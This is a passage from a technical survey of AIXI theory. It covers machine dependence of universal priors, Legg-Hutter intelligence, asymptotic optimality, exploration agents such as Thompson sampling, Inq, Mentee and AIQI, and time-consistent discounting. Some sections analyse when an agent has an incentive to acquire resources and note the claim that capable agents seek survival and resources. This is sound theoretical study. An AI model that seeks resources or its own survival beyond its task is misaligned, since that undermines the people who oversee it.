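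To turn this into a measure, Müller considers a random walk. When a universal machine reads one random bit, its treatment of the remaining input defines another machine. The walk moves to that machine if it is universal, and the process repeats with another random bit. If the walk spent a stable share of its time on each machine in the long run, that share could measure the machine's naturalness without a reference machine.

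No such stable shares exist. Müller constructs an endless chain of machines in which the $i$-th leads to the next with probability $1 - 2^{-i}$. The chance of following the chain forever is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.29, so the walk may never return. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. Relabelling a universal machine's outputs by any reversible computable rule gives another universal machine. A method that treats all machines alike must therefore give a string the same probability as all its relabelled versions. There are infinitely many of these, and infinitely many equal positive probabilities cannot add up to one or less. The same ambiguity arises in physics. We can describe a box of gas by listing the positions of its particles first or their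 velocities first, and the two encodings may give the same state different complexities.

Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. Some restricted families of machines do have a stable distribution, which removes part of the arbitrariness, but relabelling such a family produces another that is equally natural. One can still prefer a machine for reasons outside the theory, such as how easy it is to build, but that preference is then an additional assumption of the theory.

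### Can data correct a bad prior?

In the online essay *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, Cole Wyeth accepts the theorems but considers them natural. In Wyeth's view, the universal machine encodes knowledge, just as a language makes some concepts easier to express than others. Wyeth also thinks an agent is right to avoid an experiment it judges too risky, and adds that we can correct AIXI's misconceptions by giving it a suitable history of interactions instead of leaving it to discover what its actions do. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues, who concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice, propose collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximation to a universal predictor or agent on it.

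This works well in the example above. Suppose we add to the agent's history a single press of the right-hand button that gave a reward of 1. The threatening hypothesis assigned this outcome a probability of zero, so its share drops from 0.91 to 0, leaving only the original mixture $\xi$. But the data must include departures from the policy, because the share would still be 0.91 after a million more presses of the left-hand button.

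It also matters whether the machine is chosen before the data is known. For any history of $n$ steps, we can modify the construction so that the threat applies only to departures after step $n$. The history then provides no evidence against the threat, and the modification adds only about $K(n)$ bits to the description of the bad machine. So no finite data set protects against every universal machine, though it may protect against a machine chosen without knowledge of the data.

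Nobody building a real system would choose a dogmatic machine on purpose, but a machine chosen for convenience might happen to favour strong false beliefs about untried actions. Leike and Hutter's theorems are about worst cases and don't establish how common such machines are.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

The same constructions affect the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out to define machine intelligence mathematically. They take intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they score a policy by its average value over all computable environments:

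$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) \;=\; \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi \;=\; V_\xi^\pi.$$

Here $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight of environment $\nu$, and the values are those before the first percept. The score always lies strictly between 0 and 1, because some environments give reward 0 forever and others give reward 1 forever, whatever the agent does.

AIXI maximizes $V_\xi^\pi$, so it has the top score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure whenever the agent and the measure use the same $\xi$. This is not independent evidence of AIXI's intelligence, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ordering of agents in which AIXI was already at the top.

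If the agent and the measure use different machines, AIXI can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter show this by fixing the measure, choosing a computable policy that scores close to the minimum, and giving AIXI a dogmatic prior that makes it follow that policy.

Changing the measure while keeping AIXI the same can also give AIXI a low score. Suppose AIXI's first action is "left", and an environment gives a reward of 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other first action. If the measure gives this environment a weight of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 over a universal mixture, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that begins with another action scores at least 0.99. A third result uses a dogmatic prior to show that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score on some universal machine.

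Computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's maximum score on the original measure too, even though AIXI is incomputable. For example, with a discount of $0.99^t$, everything after the first 459 steps contributes less than 1 percent of the total weight, so a lookup table with AIXI's actions for those 459 steps would score within 0.01 of AIXI. With ten possible percepts, the table would need about $10^{458}$ entries, which makes it impossible to build in practice.

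*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) investigates whether the measure could serve as a practical metric, even though a program can compute it only in the limit. It also proposes a symmetric prior, which fixes the score of random behaviour at 1/2 but still allows many possible universal machines.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits, although nearly all environments are more complex. Each environment above that limit has a tiny weight, but their combined weight may not be tiny, because the number of environments grows almost as fast as their individual weights shrink. Either way, the choice of machine determines which environments fall below 100 bits.

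### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality compares agents one environment at a time, without using weights that depend on the universal machine. AIXI is Pareto optimal on every universal machine, but Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that every other policy is too, so the result does not distinguish AIXI from other agents.

No policy B can do at least as well as another policy A in every computable environment and better in at least one. If B did better somewhere, there would be a history, possible under both policies, after which A and B choose different actions while future rewards still count. Some computable environment replays the percepts of that history whatever the agent does, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes A's next action and 0 forever otherwise. A does better than B in that environment.

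This environment is computable even if A is not, because its program needs only a finite history and one action. For example, an agent that always presses left is Pareto optimal because some environment gives reward only if the first press is left. Leike extends the proof to policies that choose actions at random. The environments in the proof have finitely many internal states, so the result also holds for classes much smaller than that of all computable environments.

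So although AIXI is Pareto optimal, we can't use that to judge how good an agent it is. In his 2005 book, Hutter expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike replies that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or depends on the prior.

### AIXI as the upper bound of intelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, the June 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, places AI systems on a continuum of Legg-Hutter scores, with AIXI as the upper limit. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly at the level of the median individual human, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) exceeds large groups of experts at virtually all tasks. The report proposes using AIXI as an upper bound on superintelligence, which forecasters can otherwise approach from below by extrapolating from current systems.

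Genewein and colleagues correctly state that AIXI is optimal on average under the universal prior, not in every environment. They also say that this prior is not arbitrary, because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. Those principles may justify weights of the form $2^{-K}$, but they do not determine which machine to use when measuring $K$. Each machine therefore gives a different continuum of agents with its own endpoint, and an agent at the top of one may be near the bottom of another.

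The report also claims that, although a specialized algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, AIXI is "guaranteed to outperform more specialized algorithms eventually" as the set grows broader, provided that both have the same training data. This is true if the benchmarks' weights approach those of AIXI's prior, but breadth alone isn't enough. The measure on which AIXI scores at most 0.01 is already as broad as possible, since it gives every computable environment a positive weight.

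Genewein and colleagues suggest that universal intelligence is a continuous score that improves with more computation and data, given the right algorithms. On some machines, however, there is a large gap between the possible scores of deterministic policies. In Leike and Hutter's example, an environment in which the first action leads to either permanent reward or permanent failure has a weight of 0.999. Every deterministic policy then scores below 0.001 or above 0.999, and only policies that randomize their first action can score in between.

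The report says it does not use the Legg-Hutter score literally, and an informal picture of ever wider competence may not need an exact scale. But even the idea that there is a lot of room above human level depends on the choice of universal machine. If a program could reproduce the way a median human acts, some universal machine would place that human almost at the endpoint of the scale. The report better supports progress beyond human level with its separate list of the advantages of digital systems, such as faster processing, larger working memory and exact copying, which don't depend on that choice.

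## Does a universal agent learn to act well?

Leike and Hutter built the dogmatic prior so that it keeps AIXI from trying new actions. But a milder form of the problem arises under every universal prior. For each one, there are computable worlds in which AIXI stops experimenting too early and misses higher rewards forever, even though it predicts its own future accurately.

### What AIXI learns

Take any policy $\pi$ and any true environment $\mu$ with positive prior weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, the mixture's estimate of that policy's value approaches the true value:

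$$V_\xi^\pi(\text{history}) - V_\mu^\pi(\text{history}) \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

This is on-policy convergence, which follows from dominance and holds for every summable discount.

Both terms in the formula concern the policy the agent follows. As Leike points out, the agent need not learn the value of actions it never takes.

### Three standards

An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as an agent that knows the true environment $\mu$. The comparison starts from the history the agent has reached and uses the gap $V_\mu^* - V_\mu^\pi$ between the value of the best policy from that point on and the value of the agent's own policy $\pi$. Theorists use three versions of asymptotic optimality, which differ in how they treat occasional mistakes.

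| Version | What must go to zero | Can large mistakes recur forever? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The gap, with probability 1 | No |
| In mean | The expected gap | Yes, if their probability goes to zero |
| Weak | The average gap over all steps so far, with probability 1 | Yes, if they take up a vanishing share of the time |

Strong optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose that one button always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and that an agent presses the bad button only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It presses the bad button 20 times in the first million steps, so it is weakly optimal. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the gap is at least 0.1 at each of those steps, so it doesn't converge to zero and the agent meets neither of the other standards.

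### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010, and the journal version is Orseau (2013), *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of how a Bayesian agent can stop exploring. A safe button always gives a reward of 1/2. A risky button gives 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky button always giving 0 and probability $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to the rewards starting at step $i$, for each $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$. Its discount factor is 0.9.

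At step 0, testing the risky button once and then keeping whichever button looks better is worth 0.5875. Never testing it is worth 0.5, so some experimentation is worthwhile. Suppose that a test at step 100 yields nothing. The chance that the button will ever give a reward falls to 1/103, and another test is worth at most about 0.455. The agent therefore presses the safe button forever and never finds out if the risky button starts giving rewards at step 1,000.

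Stopping is sensible given these beliefs, and Orseau's theorem shows that no choice of weights avoids it if the hypotheses include every computable environment. Leike's version of the proof uses an environment $\mu$ with two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 1/2. "Leave" starts an excursion with no reward, and an excursion that starts at step $t$ lasts so long that the agent's value at that step is at most $1/t$. If the discount is computable, $\mu$ is too, so $\mu$ has some positive weight $w$.

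Suppose AIXI left infinitely often in this environment. Its true value at the moments of leaving would approach zero, and by on-policy convergence so would AIXI's estimate of that value. But $\mu$ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below $w$. AIXI could always stay, which is worth 1/2 if $\mu$ is true, so its estimate cannot fall below $w/2$. This contradicts the estimate approaching zero, so AIXI leaves only finitely many times. If $w$ is 1/1,024, for example, the estimate stays above 0.0004, while the true value of leaving at step 10,000 is at most 0.0001.

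Let $t_0$ be a step after which AIXI never leaves again. Another computable environment matches $\mu$ up to $t_0$ but afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that leaves. AIXI sees the same history in this environment, so it stays and collects 1/2 per step. The gap is 1/2 from then on, and AIXI fails all three standards. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

### Agents that choose without randomness

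Non-Bayesian agents face this difficulty too. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that, with a computable discount, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable deterministic environment.

The proof begins with an environment in which "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent about to press "down" three times in a row has a value of at most 0.9³ × 1/2, or about 0.36, while the optimal value is 0.5. A strongly optimal agent must therefore stop making such runs after some step $T$. A second environment differs only after $T$, when the third consecutive "down" and each one that follows it give a reward of 1. Always pressing "down" then has a value of 0.9² = 0.81. The agent never makes a run of three, so it never observes the difference and its value is at most 0.5.

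A computable deterministic policy cannot even be weakly optimal. A computable environment can simulate the policy and give a reward of 1 only when the agent's action differs from the simulated one, so the agent always gets 0.

According to Lattimore and Hutter's abstract, no agent can be strongly optimal, but their proof covers only deterministic agents. The proof depends on a definite step $T$ after which the runs end. An agent that acts partly at random can experiment less and less often without ever stopping, and one such agent does achieve strong optimality.

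### Where a Bayesian agent succeeds

In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the current state and action. The process is ergodic if every policy gets from any state to any other in finite expected time, so no mistake is permanent. Hutter's 2005 book shows that the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of finite-state ergodic processes if the effective horizon (the number of future steps that still matter after discounting) grows without limit.

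The reason is that exploring such a process to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps. If 1,000 steps are enough, they take up 10 percent of a horizon of 10,000 steps but only 0.1 percent of a horizon of a million. When the horizon is long enough, the agent could at any point disregard its past, explore from scratch and still collect nearly the best possible value. The Bayes-optimal policy's expected value is at least as high.

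The theorem requires every hypothesis in the mixture, not just the true environment, to be an ergodic process. AIXI's mixture includes worlds with permanent punishments, so AIXI lacks this guarantee even in a simple ergodic world. A dogmatic prior can keep it in any loop that provides some reward. The theorem also excludes geometric discounting, because its horizon never grows. Leike notes that with a bounded horizon, a dogmatic prior can prevent the Bayesian agent from learning to act well even when all its hypotheses are ergodic.

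### Adding exploration

An agent must explore infinitely often to be asymptotically optimal in general environments, since the world may change after its last test. It must also explore for a whole effective horizon at a time, since a reward may come only after a long sequence of actions. Occasional random actions are not always enough. If an agent explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and some feature of the world is visible only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the expected number of useful tests over all time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

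BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, adds deliberate exploration to AIXI. At each decision it calculates how much information it could expect to gain by exploring for one effective horizon, which is roughly how far it expects its beliefs to change. If the gain exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, the agent follows the most informative policy for the whole horizon and ignores reward. Otherwise it takes one step of the Bayes-optimal policy and checks again. The threshold falls slowly to zero, so the agent eventually investigates even small uncertainties.

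A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. This lets it explore without computing information gain. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero.

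In the example with the risky button, suppose again that a test failed at step 100 and that the agent has not tried since. At step 1,000, a draw has about a 0.9 percent chance of selecting an environment in which the button already gives a reward. If it does, the agent presses the button. AIXI includes the same possibility in its average and decides against the test.

Leike explains the success of Thompson sampling by sorting the hypotheses. Some have an optimal policy that also works well in the true world, so drawing them does no harm. Others promise too much, and the agent discovers this when it follows their advice and gets less than they predicted. Those that promise too little lose weight when the agent draws a better hypothesis and its rewards exceed their predictions. (This is the intuition for deterministic worlds. The general proof uses different, statistical tools.)

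Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent commits to each environment it samples. In one of Leike's examples, the agent infinitely often takes one exploratory step and must then take another, although turning back would be better in the true environment. The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), described in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), avoids such commitments. It considers exploratory expeditions of every length and decides at random, at each step, whether to continue one. It is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Because its prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of exploring goes to zero.

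The theorems for all three agents assume realizability and a countable class of environments, but their other conditions differ. In those conditions, $H_t(\varepsilon)$ is the number of steps after $t$ needed to cover all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount weight.

| Agent | Guarantee | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Weak | $H_t(\varepsilon)$ never shrinks as $t$ grows, and $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$ |
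| Thompson sampling | In mean | None on the discount, beyond a finite total and computability |
| Inq | Strong | $H_t(\varepsilon)$ stays bounded for every $\varepsilon$, and the prior has finite entropy |

Cohen, Catt and Hutter also describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike's thesis leaves that question open.

Exploration can give up a lot of reward for a small improvement. Suppose one arm of a slot machine pays 0.99, and exactly one of 1,000 other arms pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. With equal weights on the 1,000 possibilities and a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal policy always pulls the 0.99 arm. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms on average before it finds the best one. It then gains only 0.01 more per step than the 0.99 arm would give, so it needs about 50,000 more steps to make up for the loss.

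### Two doors

Suppose an agent faces two doors. Every reward is 1 behind one door and 0 behind the other. Neither door opens from the inside, and nothing indicates which is which.

An agent that walks through the wrong door gets 0 forever. An agent with perfect knowledge would also get 0 from there, so the gap between the two is zero at every later step. The trapped agent therefore counts as asymptotically optimal, even in the strong sense. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and consider it unavoidable when learning in environments with traps.

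Regret is the difference between the total reward the best policy would have collected from the beginning and the total the agent can expect to collect. After a million steps behind the wrong door, the regret is a million. Swapping the doors makes the right choice the wrong one, so no policy can keep its regret per step near zero in both versions of the world.

Asymptotic optimality in mean makes regret per step vanish if the environment is recoverable. In a recoverable environment, an agent that acts as badly as possible until step $t$ and optimally from then on may have a different expected value from $t$ onwards than an agent that acts optimally throughout, but the difference goes to zero as $t$ grows. Leike's theorem also requires discount weights that are always positive and never increase, and an effective horizon that grows more slowly than $t$. Under these conditions, Thompson sampling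 has vanishing regret per step.

Geometric discounting meets the conditions on the discount but makes recoverability hard to achieve. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 needs ten unrewarded steps to return to a good state, it loses 65 percent of its value, whether it starts back at step 10 or at step one million. With a growing horizon, the loss from the same ten steps would shrink over time.

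### Trying everything

The optimality theorems for BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq do not assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes, which makes them less reassuring than they sound. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that exploring enough to be asymptotically optimal is dangerous.

The theorem relies on the No Heaven Assumption, which is that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum of 1. Under this assumption, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent and any event, with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognizable situation recurs forever and, each time, the same computable course of action, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the theorem covers only situations that recur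 in a positive share of all steps.

For the proof, suppose the agent has tried a course of action $n$ times. Some computable environment agrees with everything observed so far but gives maximal reward forever after one more try. The agent has to do well there too, so it cannot stop at $n$ tries. This holds for every $n$, so the agent tries everything infinitely often if the opportunity keeps recurring. If an action has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 tries is about 0.00004.

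If the event is the agent's destruction, the theorem implies that the agent either gets destroyed or permanently loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because an autopilot that could no longer crash the aircraft would have lost most of its control over it. But being unable to destroy itself doesn't handicap a chess program.

Orseau's result is therefore a weaker objection to AIXI than it first appears. AIXI may stop exploring, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop. Their defence works only if AIXI's prior assigns reasonable probabilities to the dangers of exploring, which AIXI's definition does not guarantee.

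Their alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person. When Mentee expects to learn enough from the mentor's choices, it is likely to let the mentor act, and otherwise it maximizes expected reward. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never lets the mentor act. The theorem requires a bounded effective horizon, priors with finite entropy, and positive weight on both the true environment and the mentor's policy. Safety during exploration depends on how careful the mentor is.

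### Learning without a planning tree

AIXI plans by searching the whole tree of possible futures. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced most of this search with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which it uses to predict its own actions. It then chooses

$$a_t \;=\; \arg\max_a\; Q_\xi^\zeta(\text{history}, a),$$

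where $Q_\xi^\zeta$ is the expected value of taking action $a$ now and afterwards behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will ultimately follow.

Catt and colleagues state that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that this requires the agent's own policy to be among the policies in $\zeta$. Kim and Lee (2026) object in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that the proof also relies on off-policy sensibility, an assumption they consider strong and unjustified.

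Self-prediction can go wrong in a corridor where one step to the left brings a reward of 0.3 and two steps to the right bring a reward of 1. If the agent predicts that it would turn back after a first step to the right, that step looks worthless, so the agent never takes it and never tests the prediction. If the agent occasionally moves at random, it sometimes ends up one step from the larger reward and continues to it. It then learns to predict that it will continue from that position, which makes the first step to the right attractive.

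Kim and Lee add such moves by making the agent act at random with a fixed probability $\tau$. If the true environment has positive weight in $\xi$ and the agent's own policy has positive weight in $\zeta$, the gap eventually stays below a margin $\varepsilon$ that depends on $\tau$. They use geometric discounting in the proof but don't assume off-policy sensibility. Because the agent never stops making random moves, the gap does not shrink to zero.

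Kim and Lee's other agent, AIQI, predicts its return directly from the history and the action it is considering, without a model of the environment. The return is the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps. AIQI takes a random action with probability $\tau$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted return. Because the return from a step is known only $H$ steps later, AIQI inserts past returns into its record every $N$ steps, and it keeps $N$ such records with different starting points. It also rounds returns down to one of $M$ levels.

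For a discount factor $\gamma$, the theorem guarantees that the gap eventually stays within a chosen $\varepsilon$, with probability 1, under these conditions:

- $\tau \le \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ and $M \ge 10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$.
- $H$ is long enough that later rewards make up at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ of the total discount weight.
- $N \ge H + \log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$.
- For every environment in the class, the predictors for each record include the true probabilities of the returns under AIQI's own policy.

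With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for example, AIQI can look 66 steps ahead, distinguish 1,000 levels of return, insert returns every 104 steps and act at random once in 1,000 steps.

The last condition is a grain-of-truth assumption, but a more demanding one than AIXI's. AIXI's hypotheses need only include the true environment, while AIQI's predictors must cover the returns produced by its own behaviour, which depends on those predictors. Kim and Lee resolve this circularity with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device for self-reference, and assume that the environment's probabilities can be estimated with the same oracle.

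Under the same conditions, AIQI also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal value for any mixture over the class. After any history, the gap between its value and the optimal value in the mixture is at most the average of its gaps in the individual environments, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

AIQI can fall into traps because it explores at random. If one of two buttons is fatal and the agent makes a random choice once in 1,000 steps, it has a 1/2,000 chance per step of pressing the fatal button by accident. The chance that it does so within 10,000 steps is over 99 percent. Under the theorem, the agent still counts as nearly optimal afterwards.

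AIQI also learns less than AIXI from other agents' experience. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy can become optimal in every environment of a class from histories generated by another policy, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class can too. Kim and Lee construct cases in which AIQI does not come within a small margin of optimal performance from such histories, even when its predictors include all computable variable-order Markov models.

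Suppose the recorded data in the corridor come from someone who turns back nine times in ten after the first step to the right. That step then has an average return of about 0.1, so AIQI prefers the 0.3 on the left. An agent that models the corridor can learn from the same data that two steps to the right bring a reward of 1. Wyeth's proposal to correct AIXI's misconceptions with a suitable history therefore carries over to AIQI only if the history contains good behaviour as well as informative events.

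## How much depends on looking far ahead?

The discount determines how much an agent cares about later rewards, and several earlier results depended on it. The waiting game had no best policy without a summable discount, and the guarantee that a Bayesian agent learns to act well in ergodic processes required a growing effective horizon. The horizon also matters for the claim that capable agents will seek survival and resources, since an agent that hardly values the future has little reason to invest in it.

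### Why a best policy exists

Because AIXI's rewards are bounded and its discount is summable, every policy has a finite value, and policies that agree for long enough have nearly equal values. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses this fact to prove that an optimal policy exists. The proof starts with a sequence of policies whose values approach the highest possible value. With finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many ways to act during the first $k$ steps, so infinitely many of these policies must act the same way during those steps. Repeating this selection among the remaining policies for ever larger $k$ defines a single policy, which attains the maximum because differences in the distant future hardly affect the value.

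The proof needs both the discount and finite sets of actions and percepts. An agent that can name any positive whole number $n$ and receives a reward of $1 - 1/n$ has no best action, whatever discount it uses.

### How far ahead the agent looks

Besides fixed lifetimes and geometric discounts, theorists have studied moving windows and quadratic discounts. A moving window always gives equal weight to the next $H$ steps. A quadratic discount gives step $t$ the weight $1/(t(t+1))$, which falls more and more gradually. The table shows how many steps pass before only 1 percent of the remaining weight is left.

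| Discount | Horizon at step 100 | Horizon at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 20,000 steps | about 19,700 | about 9,900 |
| Moving window of 100 steps | 99 | 99 |
| Geometric, factor 0.9 | 44 | 44 |
| Geometric, factor 0.99 | 459 | 459 |
| Quadratic | 9,900 | 990,000 |

For geometric discounting, the horizon is the smallest $k$ with $\gamma^k \le 0.01$, which is about 43.7 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 458.2 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

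*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) measures the horizon as the number of steps until half the discount weight on future rewards remains. The horizon is 7 steps for a discount factor of 0.9 and 69 for 0.99. Under the quadratic discount, it equals the agent's age. Hutter likes this property because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance, and suggests that people aged $k$ rarely plan more than about $k$ years ahead.

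### Keeping to a plan

In one version of the waiting game, the first press pays 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. At step 1, an agent with a two-step window plans to wait and press at step 2. At step 2 it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at the next step, and waits again. At every step the optimal plan within its window is to press at the next step, but it replaces that plan each time, so it never presses and gets nothing.

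Hutter (2002) warns in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that an agent can also perform very poorly with a longer window, such as one that reaches step $k^2$ when the agent is at step $k$. In the waiting game, such an agent would always plan to press at the end of its window, but that end keeps moving later, so it would never press.

Lattimore and Hutter characterize the discounts that avoid this problem. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent, at step $k$, gives to a reward at step $t$. Its plans stay consistent in every environment exactly when there is a number $\alpha_k$ for each $k$ such that

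$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

The agent may rescale all the remaining weights as it ages, but it may not change their ratios. If the ratio between the weights of two future steps did change, we could offer the agent a choice between a reward at one step and a reward at the other, sized so that its preference would switch.

AIXI satisfies this condition by definition, because the weight $\gamma_t$ of step $t$ is the same whenever the agent considers it. Fixed lifetimes, geometric discounts and quadratic discounts are therefore all consistent. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) states that exponential (geometric) discounting is the only consistent kind. This is true if the weight may depend only on the delay, a result Robert Strotz published in 1955. It does not apply to the quadratic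 discount, whose weights also depend on the agent's age.

Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe people, is inconsistent over time. With a weight of 1/(1 + delay in days), \$110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 and \$100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, so a person prefers the \$110. Thirty days later, the \$110 is worth 55 and the \$100 is worth 100, so the person takes the \$100.

An agent that knows it is inconsistent can treat its future selves as other players in a game. In the waiting game with a two-step window, Lattimore and Hutter find two stable arrangements, one in which the agent presses at odd steps and one in which it presses at even steps. The agent at step 1 does better under the second, which brings 2/3 instead of 1/2. They also prove that the loss from inconsistency, judged by the agent's original weights, is at most roughly the sum of the changes in its weights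 over time. Small inconsistencies, such as those from rounding errors in a geometric discount, therefore do little harm.

### Can we drop the discount?

An obvious alternative, maximizing the average reward over an endless future, fails in general, as Hutter explains in a 2006 paper. In the waiting game, a single reward contributes nothing to an infinite average, so pressing is no better than waiting forever. Moving the discount factor gradually toward 1 doesn't solve the problem either. The best time to press is step 3 with a factor of 0.9, step 31 with 0.999 and step 316 with 0.99999, and in the limit the agent never presses.

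The long-run average reward may not exist. If an environment gives a reward of 1 once, then 0 twice, 1 four times, 0 eight times and so on, the average so far keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, so it has no limit.

Removing the discount means adding an assumption about the environment. Theorists can restore the limit by assuming, for example, that the environment is an ergodic process with finitely many states. Hutter objects that the real world is not ergodic, since losing an arm is irreversible. Lattimore and Hutter consider a different restriction, under which the expected value of all future rewards must shrink to zero over time. Legg and Hutter had similarly proposed letting the environment limit the rewards instead of giving the agent a discount.

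Hutter proves that if the long-run average reward and the discounted future value both converge, their limits are equal, so the choice between them matters less than one might expect. This holds for any sequence of bounded rewards and any summable discount whose weights never increase.

### Looking one step ahead

A very short horizon can protect AIXI from a dogmatic prior. In the task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI still succeeds if it looks only one step ahead, because the threat of future punishment then doesn't affect its choices.

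In this construction, the punishment begins as soon as the agent departs from the policy, so even a one-step agent takes it into account. But that agent compares the punishment only with the next reward it expects from following the policy. At the steps where the policy guesses wrong, the agent learns to expect almost no reward from following it and tries the other bit. That guess earns 1, which had zero probability under the hypothesis that departures are punished, so the hypothesis's own probability drops to zero. An agent that looked three steps ahead would always expect the policy to guess right once in those three steps, and the threat of punishment would again deter it from departing.

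The one-step agent succeeds under every universal prior, by a counting argument. Let $w$ be the starting weight of the true environment. The agent chooses the guess with the highest expected reward, so the hypotheses that favour its guess always have a combined weight of at least $w$, before rescaling. Each wrong guess removes at least that much from a total that starts at no more than 1, so the agent makes fewer than $1/w$ mistakes. This guarantee is much weaker than a passive forecaster's. For an environment with a 100-bit description, the limit is $2^{100}$ mistakes instead of 100.

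Short horizons work here because a guess doesn't affect later bits. In most tasks, though, actions affect later opportunities. Hutter notes that a horizon of five steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

### When is it worth acquiring resources?

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.5 at every step. It can instead spend ten steps without any reward to acquire resources that raise its reward to 1 forever. Carrying on as before has a value of 0.5, and investing has a value of $\gamma^{10}$. Investing is better only if

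$$\gamma^{10} > 0.5, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma > 0.5^{1/10} \approx 0.933.$$

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the investment at 0.35 and declines it, while one with a discount factor of 0.99 values it at 0.90 and accepts. The minimum discount factor for accepting is higher when the preparation takes longer and lower when the gain is larger.

| Steps without reward | Threshold for a rise from 0.5 to 1 | Threshold for a rise from 0.9 to 1 |
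|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.9931 | 0.9989 |
| 1,000 | 0.99931 | 0.99989 |

With a fixed lifetime, the ten-step investment is worth making only if more than 20 steps remain. With the quadratic discount, it is worth making only after step 10, and a thousand-step investment with the same gain is worth making only after step 1,000. An agent with this discount therefore becomes willing to take on longer projects as it ages.

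Whether the attempt is worthwhile also depends on its chance of success and on the agent's beliefs. If the attempt has a 60 percent chance of success and failure leaves the agent with nothing, the ten-step threshold rises to about 0.982. If the chance of success is below 50 percent, no discount factor makes the attempt worthwhile. Under the indifference prior, even a very patient AIXI has no reason to acquire anything.

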